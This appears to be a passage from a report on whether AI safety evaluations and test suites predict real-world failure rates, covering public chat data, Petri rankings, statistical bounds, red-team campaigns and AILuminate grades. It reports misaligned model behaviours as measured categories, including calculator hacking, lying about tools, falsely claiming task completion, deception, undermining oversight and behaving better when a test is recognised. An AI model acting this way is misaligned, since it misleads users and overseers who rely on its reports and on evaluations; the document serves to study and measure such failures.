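In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models, including the older o3, and 19 categories. The production rates spanned four orders of magnitude, and 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. For a failure that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an auditor might estimate anything from about 1 to 110, which is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one. WildChat also reproduced GPT-5.1's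 calculator hacking at a rate similar to production, although no earlier model had behaved that way in the original conversations.

Sheahan and Carroll report estimation errors about 37 times larger in the six categories they consider closest to the work of AI agents, including lying about tools, fabricating facts and falsely claiming to have completed a task, than in the other categories. This number is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 times that they give for all misaligned behaviour, which includes the same six categories. A few extreme cases or a different way of averaging may explain it. Larger errors in these categories are still plausible, because many of the sampled conversations gave a model little opportunity to misreport a long task. About two thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of only a greeting.

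Even this test was easy, because the production rates came from ChatGPT. Nobody has shown that old chat logs can predict failures in a coding agent such as Codex, where tasks are usually long.

Outside researchers are at a further disadvantage because they usually can't see a model's reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the graders, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. The effect depends on the type of failure, and Sheahan and Carroll found that hiding the reasoning roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. This makes sense because graders can hardly detect the concealment without evidence that the model was uncertain.

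### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. They compared the resulting ranking of models with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented conversations. Petri's multi-turn scenarios are designed to draw out serious misbehaviour, such as deception or undermining human oversight.

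Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and the rank correlation was 0.973, where 1 means the rankings are identical and a value around 0 means they are unrelated. Only two of the 55 pairs of models changed order. Together, these figures imply that one model moved two places and two others moved one place each.

The agreement is surprising because the two tests have so little in common. WildChat uses everyday messages from 2023 and 2024, while Petri stages elaborate scenarios that tempt models to misbehave. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and say they don't know which is right. WildChat may measure a general tendency to behave well that carries over to high-stakes situations. If so, ordinary conversations would help predict rare and dangerous behaviour, and failure-seeking suites would rank models much as real use does. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend mostly on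 ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, which WildChat also measures. In that case, both tests would track general quality, and neither ranking would be much help in predicting sabotage or deception.

A third possibility is that both rankings mainly reflect the models' release dates. Sheahan and Carroll plotted both sets of scores against release date and saw similar trends. If newer models do better on both tests, the rankings will agree even if the tests measure unrelated things, just as children's heights and vocabularies both increase with age. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would remove most of this effect. Scoring Petri's high-stakes scenarios separately from its ordinary faults would help decide between Sheahan and Carroll's two explanations.

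The comparison has some smaller weaknesses. The judge was an OpenAI model and may favour models trained under OpenAI's policies. Repeating the test with o3 as judge left the order of the 15 models almost unchanged, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. Some points on the published Petri chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred the models' names from release dates. Neither side of the comparison is a production rate, so the two tests could agree on which model is worst and both be wrong by a factor of a hundred about how often it fails in real use.

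### How far the results carry

Every production rate in these studies comes from successive, closely related models from one company. The main forecasts also leave out businesses and people who don't let OpenAI use their data. These users may make different requests and encounter different failures. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to test how well public data predicts their own models' behaviour, partly because WildChat consists of conversations with earlier OpenAI models and may predict the behaviour of later ones unusually well.

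The same graders supplied both the forecasts and the measured rates, so only a separate check, such as user complaints or expert review, could reveal a kind of harm that they always miss.

The method also works only for failures that are common enough to count, and OpenAI puts the limit in these experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A sample of that size would probably miss a failure that occurs once in a million messages, but a service that sends a billion replies a day could produce a thousand such failures daily. OpenAI still relies on red-teaming and other targeted tests for these rarer failures, and there is no measured production rate to compare the results with.

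### The evaluation gap

Evidence from outside OpenAI is broader but much less exact. In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. The report covers research published before December 2025, so it predates OpenAI's study.

Language models that researchers trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as the original models. This is good evidence that two models with similar scores can fail at very different rates. The researchers found these errors by experiment, so a test suite with the right prompts could presumably find them too.

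In a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. This doesn't by itself contradict the benchmarks. A model that fails 1% of the time, as a 99% score would suggest, would give about 3,000 bad answers in 300,000 interactions. Showing a gap would require both the rate of unsafe answers in use and a forecast to compare it with.

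Much of the remaining evidence is about ability. Bengio and colleagues cite an AI agent whose code worked but still needed considerable human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. They also cite a finding that a model's accuracy on its own poorly predicts how well a person performs with its help. Their explanations for the evaluation gap include models having seen the test questions in training and multiple-choice formats that allow shortcuts. These problems make models look better in tests than in use, whereas safety suites built from hard prompts usually make them look worse. Readers therefore can't correct for the gap by applying the same adjustment to every score.

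The software around a model can also make its failure rate in production differ from its rate in a test suite. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares six models' safety scores when they receive benchmark prompts directly and when the prompts pass through a scaffold, a program that may split a task among several calls to the model and combine the answers. Scaffolds raised the failure rate by about 7 percentage points. Both sets of scores come from tests rather than real incidents, but the difference gives developers who build on a published model a reason to rerun the suite in their own product before relying on its score.

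Independent studies that compare a suite's scores with later harm to users are harder to find, partly because data on that harm is scarce. Bengio and colleagues note that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it difficult to judge how well current practices reduce risk. Without counts of both incidents and the uses in which they could have occurred, researchers cannot measure how accurately any suite predicts the rate of harm.

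### Forecasts still to be checked

OpenAI has kept using deployment simulation since the study. In its September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, it reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. Williams and colleagues also published forecasts of how often GPT-5.5 would misbehave as an internal coding agent, but no measured rates to compare them with. OpenAI could check both sets of predictions by running the same monitors on the models' real work.

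The forecast for GPT-5.5 in ordinary chat is a potential harassment violation in about 0.056% of turns, compared with a measured rate of 0.063% for GPT-5.4. Such forecasts are typically off by a factor of 1.5, so GPT-5.5's true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.037% to 0.084%. That range includes GPT-5.4's rate, so the forecast doesn't show whether the newer model is better or worse.

In a forum post about their study, Williams and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". Such a scorecard would need little more than the forecast, the measured rate and the previous model's rate for each category. Readers need the previous model's rate to check whether the forecast was more accurate than assuming no change.

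## Whether a suite result supports a probability claim

Only a developer with production logs can check a suite against measured failure rates. Everyone else has to draw conclusions from the suite result alone, which often includes no failures. Using the tested prompts to estimate the failure rate for the process that produced them is mostly arithmetic, but researchers disagree about how to get from that estimate to a failure rate in real use.

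### When prompts are independent random draws

If a model passes all 520 prompts drawn independently from Q, Kaur's upper limit of 0.57% applies to its suite failure rate. But passing does little to rule out rates well below that limit. A model that fails 1 time in 1,000 would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time. The table gives Kaur's figures for other rates.

| True suite failure rate | Chance of passing 520 prompts cleanly | Chance of passing 2,100 cleanly | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% |
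|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

Most public suites are large enough to rule out a failure rate of 1%. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is too few to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. Comparing two models takes even more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails 0.5% of the time and one that fails 1% of the time, testers need about 3,700 prompts for each. With 520 prompts each, the chance is 23%.

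*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) sets a more demanding goal by defining reliability as the chance of completing a number of future uses without any failure. If the true failure rate is at the 0.57% limit, a model that has passed 520 prompts has a 5% chance of passing another 520 and a 0.3% chance of passing another 1,000. Even if the true rate is 1 failure in 1,000, the chance of passing 1,000 prompts is 37%.

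### Related prompts and repeated responses

Few suites consist of independent draws, since variants of one template tend to pass or fail together. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1) × (correlation between variants),

where m is the number of variants per template. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A suite of 520 prompts then has an effective sample size of about 153, and the upper limit after a clean result rises from 0.57% to about 1.9%. Kaur warns that this is a rough correction and prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate. In this example, that model puts the limit at about 1.2%, still twice the figure for independent draws.

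Readers can rarely make such corrections because developers don't publish the necessary counts. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both failures and tests. None of the nine disclosures described how strongly the results were correlated.

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, which puts the failure rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and Anthropic had sampled five for each prompt, or 1,640 in all. Each of the four prompts could have produced between one and five harmful responses, so the rate per response could be anything from 0.24% to 1.2%.

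In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave four models 90 prompts based on AIR-Bench, five from each of 18 risk categories, and sampled 100 responses per prompt from each model at the least random setting. With only three responses per prompt, the models had safety scores between 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1, and several showed no failures on a large majority of prompts. With 100 responses, every model failed at least once on more of the prompts. This is expected, because a prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 94% chance of producing three safe responses in a row but only a 13% chance of producing 100.

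Broadwater concludes that shallow tests can hide differences in reliability. That is true for individual prompts, but testing each prompt once doesn't understate the suite failure rate. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 2% chance of failing on a single try, so repetition isn't needed to get an accurate average over many prompts. Repetition shows which prompts are unreliable but provides little information about prompts outside the suite. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 9,000 responses from each model are equivalent to about 293 independent ones, and repeating the same prompts more times could not raise that figure above 300.

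Broadwater forecasts incidents by multiplying a model's failure rate by the number of queries. At 100,000 queries, the forecast is 5,361 harmful responses for Google's Gemma 3N E4B and 1,262 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. It is valid only if users send the 90 test prompts, or others that the models mishandle equally often. Even the comparison between the two models depends on what counts as a failure. Gemma fails 4.2 times as often if only harmful responses count, 11.4 times as often if other failures to refuse count too, and 2.5 times as often if incoherent replies also count.

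### The case for claiming only that failures exist

All these limits apply to the suite failure rate. On the strictest view, a suite that testers didn't draw at random from real use can't support any estimate of the failure rate in use, and a failure in it shows only that the model can fail.

The simplest argument for this view is Kaur's extreme case of a model that passes the whole suite and still fails almost every user. Nobody expects to meet such a model, but much slighter problems with selection can also ruin an estimate. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of any sample average, random or not. For a test suite it becomes

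suite failure rate − failure rate in use = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the share of all real prompts that are in the suite, and σ is the standard deviation of results across real use, where a failure is 1 and a safe response is 0. The correlation between a prompt being in the suite and its result being a failure is ρ. The formula is closely related to the covariance identity, but it averages over real use, so it holds even when the suite doesn't cover all of that use, as long as every suite prompt is one that users actually send.

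Suppose users send a billion prompts, the model fails on 0.11% of them, and the suite contains 500 of those prompts. Then √((1 − f)/f) is about 1,414 and σ is about 0.033. If the correlation between being in the suite and causing a failure is 0.0019, the error is 0.0019 × 1,414 × 0.033, or about 8.9 percentage points, which raises the suite failure rate to about 9%. With random sampling, the correlation would typically be near 1/√N, where N is the number of real prompts. Here that is about 0.00003, a sixtieth as large.

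*Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives an approximate formula for how many random draws would have the same average squared error:

n_eff ≈ f / ((1 − f)ρ²).

For the suite of 500, this effective sample size is 0.14, so the suite estimates the failure rate in use less accurately than a single randomly chosen prompt would. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the more familiar effective sample size, used for reweighting, measures only the precision lost to unequal weights and does not account for selection bias.

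Opinion polls show the problem in practice. Before the 2016 US presidential election, about 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, answered surveys about how they would vote. Meng found a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump, which made the data only as accurate as a random sample of about 400 people. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports similar losses for a poll on the 2024 election. In the largest states, selection reduced the effective sample size by more than 99%. Unlike pollsters, who try to represent the population, designers of safety suites often choose prompts because they are hard.

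In *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, Goldman and Tsotsos (2024) applied Meng's formula to the test sets used for image classifiers and concluded that such tests have little statistical foundation. Collecting more images doesn't help, because even a billion would be a tiny fraction of all possible images. Balancing the set for weather, lighting or location doesn't help either, because the selection within each group still isn't random. They recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead of measuring its accuracy.

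*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* also argues for random sampling. In its PRISM example, the bias came from sampling user-rejected responses about twice as often as others, which amounts to a correlation of only 0.029. The paper adds that nobody can verify a correction for such selection from the graded responses alone.

These arguments are convincing against reading a suite score as an estimate of the failure rate in use, but weaker against more modest claims. The correlation of 0.0019 looks negligible mainly because the suite contains so few of the billion prompts. If the model failed on all 500 prompts in the suite, the correlation would still be only 0.021. Testers also know something about how they chose the prompts. If they deliberately looked for failures, ρ is probably positive and the suite failure rate is probably higher than the rate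 in use. Meng calls it foolish to ignore large datasets just because they aren't random, but Meng's examples cover most of a population, which no suite does.

Taken literally, the strict view would also rule out operational tests, because a random sample of last month's conversations is not a random sample of next month's. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that a hospital could treat a year's X-rays as a random sample if the images change little from year to year. Accepting that linking assumption raises the question of which others are acceptable.

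### Claims that depend on a stated link to real use

A more permissive view is that a suite can support a claim about real use as long as the claim includes its assumptions. Suppose no kind of prompt is more than M times as common in use as in the suite, so that w(x) never exceeds M, and suppose a share e of real use is uncovered. In the covered part, the contribution to the failure rate in use is

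Σ Q(x) w(x) p(x) ≤ M × Σ Q(x) p(x),

which is M times the suite failure rate. In the uncovered part, the model could at worst fail every time. Therefore

failure rate in use ≤ e + M × suite failure rate.

In the worked example with ordinary and sensitive prompts, M is 1.98 when the suite has equal numbers of each. If only one suite prompt in 20 were ordinary, M would be about 20. Even if the suite covered all use, the 0.57% limit from 520 prompts with no failures would then become about 11.5%. At that M, the model would have to pass about 60,000 independent prompts to bring the limit on the failure rate in use down to 0.1%.

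If a suite leaves out 1% of real use, no number of clean prompts can bring the upper limit on the failure rate below 1%. However, the developer can exclude use in which the failure in question is impossible. For example, a suite used only to support a claim about child exploitation need not include a child's question about fractions, because that question gives a model little chance to help an abuser.

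Safety engineers already make claims in this conditional form. They write *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition under which the claim covers "a given application in a given operating environment". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0, in which doubts about the argument are called *defeaters*. For an argument based on a clean result, an obvious defeater would be that users ask things the suite leaves out, and a documented value of e would be one way to answer it. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) sets a milder requirement, telling researchers who choose benchmark problems without random sampling to discuss how this affects the generality of their conclusions.

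M and e are hard to determine because neither can come from the suite. If a tester assumes that M is 20, the resulting 11.5% limit is only as reliable as that guess. Kaur's comparison of AdvBench and HarmBench with ordinary traffic suggests that M could be far larger for those suites. A developer with enough logs to establish that e is below 0.1% could usually avoid the problem by sampling prompts from them.

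The bound is more useful to outside auditors. A developer could sort its traffic into the suite's categories and disclose M and e without handing over any conversations. The auditor would still have to assume that, within each category, the model fails as often on the suite's prompts as on users' prompts. If the developer can disclose every category's share of traffic, reweighting gives a tighter result because it doesn't treat every prompt as if it were the most under-represented one.

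### Passing a harder test

Testers may feel entitled to a stronger claim if their prompts are harder than what users send, reasoning that a model that withstands jailbreaks should also cope with ordinary questions.

By the covariance identity, this reasoning is valid if the suite covers all of real use and Cov_Q(w, p) is zero or negative, as it is when the suite over-represents the prompts that the model fails on most. A tester who can establish both conditions can apply the 0.57% limit to real use unchanged, without knowing M.

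The prompts must be hard for the model under test, though, not just for people or earlier models. Suppose 90% of a suite consists of elaborate jailbreaks that the model has learned to recognise, and these succeed only 0.1% of the time. The other 10% are plainly worded risky questions, on which the model fails 2% of the time. The suite failure rate is 0.29%. If 99% of the questions in real use are plainly worded, the failure rate in use is 1.98%, almost seven times as high, even though the suite looks harder.

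Engineers who test physical products under extra heat or load face the same problem. Goldman and Tsotsos note that these accelerated tests are informative only when engineers understand how the product fails, and that nobody understands this for neural networks. Broadwater's study, for example, treats more random word choice as a form of stress. In its first experiment, Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.5% at the least random setting to 7.6% at the most random. But in the main experiment, GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% to 3% as randomness increased. Most of that drop must have come from fewer incoherent replies, because harmful responses and other failures to refuse made up only 1.7 percentage points of the original 8%. Whether a condition acts as stress therefore depends on the model and the kind of failure.

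Conventional software testing has the same problem. In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini (1996) considered it hard to choose a realistic mix of test inputs and even harder to choose a pessimistic one.

Uncovered use can defeat the argument even when every suite prompt really is hard. If u is the failure rate in uncovered use, then

failure rate in use = (1 − e) × [suite failure rate + Cov_Q(w, p)] + e × u,

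with w rescaled to average 1 over the suite. However negative the covariance, the last term remains. Suppose a model fails on 0.5% of a suite of difficult single messages and on 0.05% of the single messages that users send. If 2% of real use consists of long conversations, in which the model fails 30% of the time, its failure rate in use is 0.98 × 0.05% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 0.65%. That is higher than its failure rate on the difficult suite.

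The argument is therefore most reliable for narrow claims, such as a claim about single English messages that ask for help with fraud. For these claims, testers can grade a small random sample of real messages to check whether the model fails less often on them than on the suite.

### Results as evidence that shifts belief

A developer deciding whether to release a model can ask how much a suite result should change someone's belief that the model is unsafe, and may not need a guaranteed limit on its failure rate.

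Bertolino and Strigini preferred this approach to the usual confidence levels when a program has passed all its tests. Suppose a series of tests has a 95% chance of exposing a fault if the program has one. If two programs pass, the testers can claim 95% confidence in both. But if past experience gave the first program a 50% chance of being fault-free and the second a 5% chance, passing raises those chances to 95% and 51%. It would be unreasonable to trust the two programs equally despite their identical test results.

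Kaur applies the same reasoning to failure rates. The *likelihood ratio* of a result is its probability if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. If an unsafe model fails at rate p_u and an acceptable one at rate p_s, the ratio for n independent clean prompts is

[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ.

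A likelihood ratio near 1 means that the result should barely change anyone's estimate of whether the model is unsafe. If an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%, the ratio for 520 prompts with no failures is 0.77. Someone who thought the two equally likely should lower the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to 44%.

The table starts from even odds in each row and assumes that an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one.

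| Failure rate of an unsafe model | Chance it is unsafe after 520 clean prompts | Chance it is unsafe after one failure in 520 | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 13% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 44% | 61% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 49% | 66% | 46,049 |

Kaur therefore argues that safety benchmarks are worth more than their harshest critics allow. When failures are fairly common, a clean result on 520 prompts is strong evidence, and by Kaur's measure stronger than a single observed failure. This comparison needs care, as the first row shows. An unsafe model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence that a model is acceptable. The unsafe rate must be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for a single failure to be evidence of danger, but weaker evidence than a clean result is of safety.

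How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as acceptable. The test results must then be 100 times less likely to come from an unsafe model than from an acceptable one, a likelihood ratio of 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes 915 prompts without a failure, by Kaur's figures, if an unsafe model fails 1% of the time, and 92,097 if it fails 0.01% of the time. Kaur concludes that for the rarest failures developers should stop enlarging their suites and rely on other kinds of evidence.

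This approach still needs a linking assumption, because the rates in the formula are suite failure rates, and a model can be unsafe in use without failing more often on the suite. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an unsafe model's extra failures all lie outside the suite, so that it does as well on the suite as an acceptable model. In the first row, the likelihood ratio for a clean result then rises from 0.07 to 0.35, and the chance that the model is unsafe rises from 7% to 26%. Even with unlimited prompts and no failures, that chance would not fall below 23%.

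### When a failed attack is evidence of safety

The same calculation applies to red teams that adapt their attacks to the model. Let q₁ be the chance that a whole attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

If a red-team campaign succeeds with probability q₁ = 0.9 on an unsafe model and q₀ = 0.1 on an acceptable one, a failed campaign is 1/9 as likely with an unsafe model, so it cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold. A fixed suite would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to cut the odds as much, if unsafe models failed on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable models on 0.05%. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, the ratio is only two thirds, because the attack works almost as well on acceptable models. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, a failed campaign is no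 evidence of safety. A high success rate on unsafe models is therefore not enough to make an attack a good safety test, because the attack also has to fail on acceptable models.

These values are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. To measure q₁, testers need a *positive control*, a model they know to be unsafe. They could, for example, train a copy of the model to give the forbidden help and see how often the red team gets that help. If the red team never succeeds with the copy, its failure with the real model may only mean that the attack is poor. Medical laboratories similarly include a sample known to be infected to check that a test can detect the infection.

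Twenty campaigns against a control would estimate q₁ only roughly. If 18 succeeded, q₁ could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. With q₀ at 0.1, one failed campaign against the real model would then cut the odds of its being unsafe by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 73. Testers also have to count each campaign as one trial. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, counting them as a hundred trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

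Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against those models. An older model can sometimes serve as the reference. In Anthropic's computer-use tests, the attacker never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and this result is more informative because the same attacker did succeed against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A control can also mislead, because a model trained to comply openly may be much easier to break than one whose dangerous behaviour appears only in rare circumstances. If the real model recognises the test and behaves better because of it, q₁ from the control is too high and a failed attack looks more informative than it is. It is harder to estimate q₀, because testers need a model they already know to be acceptable. When no estimate is available, Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀, which errs on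 the side of caution by understating the evidence.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes how safety case writers assign a probability to each piece of evidence and combine these into confidence in the overall claim. Kaur's likelihood ratios could supply some of those probabilities, but Kaur has not worked out how to combine them across different kinds of evidence and doubts that the approach will work on real safety cases. For instance, two test suites built from the same older prompts should not count as two independent reasons to believe a model is safe.

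### What an AILuminate grade claims

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an organisation with members from industry, universities and civil society. It grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the official test for version 1.1 uses 12,000 hidden prompts per language, with 1,000 for each of 12 hazards, such as violent crime and self-harm. A group of models judges which responses violate the benchmark's rules.

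MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* defines most grades relative to a reference, which is a composite of the two small open models that do best on the benchmark. A system is Good if it produces between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as the reference, Very Good below that range, Fair above it up to three times as many, and Poor beyond that. A grade of Good therefore doesn't imply a particular failure rate. It would mean a rate of 1% to 3% if the reference fails 2% of the time, and 5% to 15% if it fails 10% of the time.

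MLCommons says that its benchmark uses artificial prompts and tests only single exchanges, and that the scores are uncertain. It says a good grade indicates that a system is "relatively safe, not that it is risk free". MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require companies that advertise a grade to name the language, the benchmark version and the exact system, and allow comparisons only between results from the same version and language. None of these statements gives a probability of failure in use; at most, they come close to a conditional claim about the hazards and kinds of user that the benchmark covers.

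The top grade, Excellent, is the exception to the relative scale because it requires fewer than 0.1% violating responses. If each of the 12,000 prompts counts once, a system can earn it with up to 11 violations. But even if the prompts were independent draws, the 95% upper limit on its violation rate would be below 0.1% only with six or fewer. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, and with 1,000 prompts a system can be below 0.1% only if it has no violations. The upper limit would then still be 0.3%. None of the 15 systems in the published version 1.0 results, from 2024, received an overall grade of Excellent.

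MLCommons describes its Good grade in one answer as a "competitive level of safety" and in another as the "minimum acceptable level". A comparison with two small models can support the first description but not the second, because whether a level is acceptable depends on how often the system fails in use and how much harm each failure does. MLCommons also says that a Good grade indicates "as low or lower risk" than the reference models within the tested scope. This is true of a given product only if the comparison, which weights all hazards equally, still holds for the mix of hazards in that product's use. In the AIR-Bench example, weighting the categories by real use reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B.
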